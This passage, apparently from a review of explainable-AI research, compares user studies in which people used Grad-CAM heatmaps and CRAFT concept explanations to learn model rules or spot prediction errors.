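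The two sets of experiments are compatible because they tested different tasks. Participants in the husky study learned a rule from many maps and applied it to new images, while those in HIVE judged a prediction from the maps of a single image. Grad-CAM helped with the first task when the rule concerned a visible place in the image, but it did little to help people recognise errors.

Fel and colleagues used the same three scenarios as Colin and colleagues to test whether concepts would help where heatmaps had not. CRAFT, which shows people example crops as well as locations, brought a significant improvement in two of the three.
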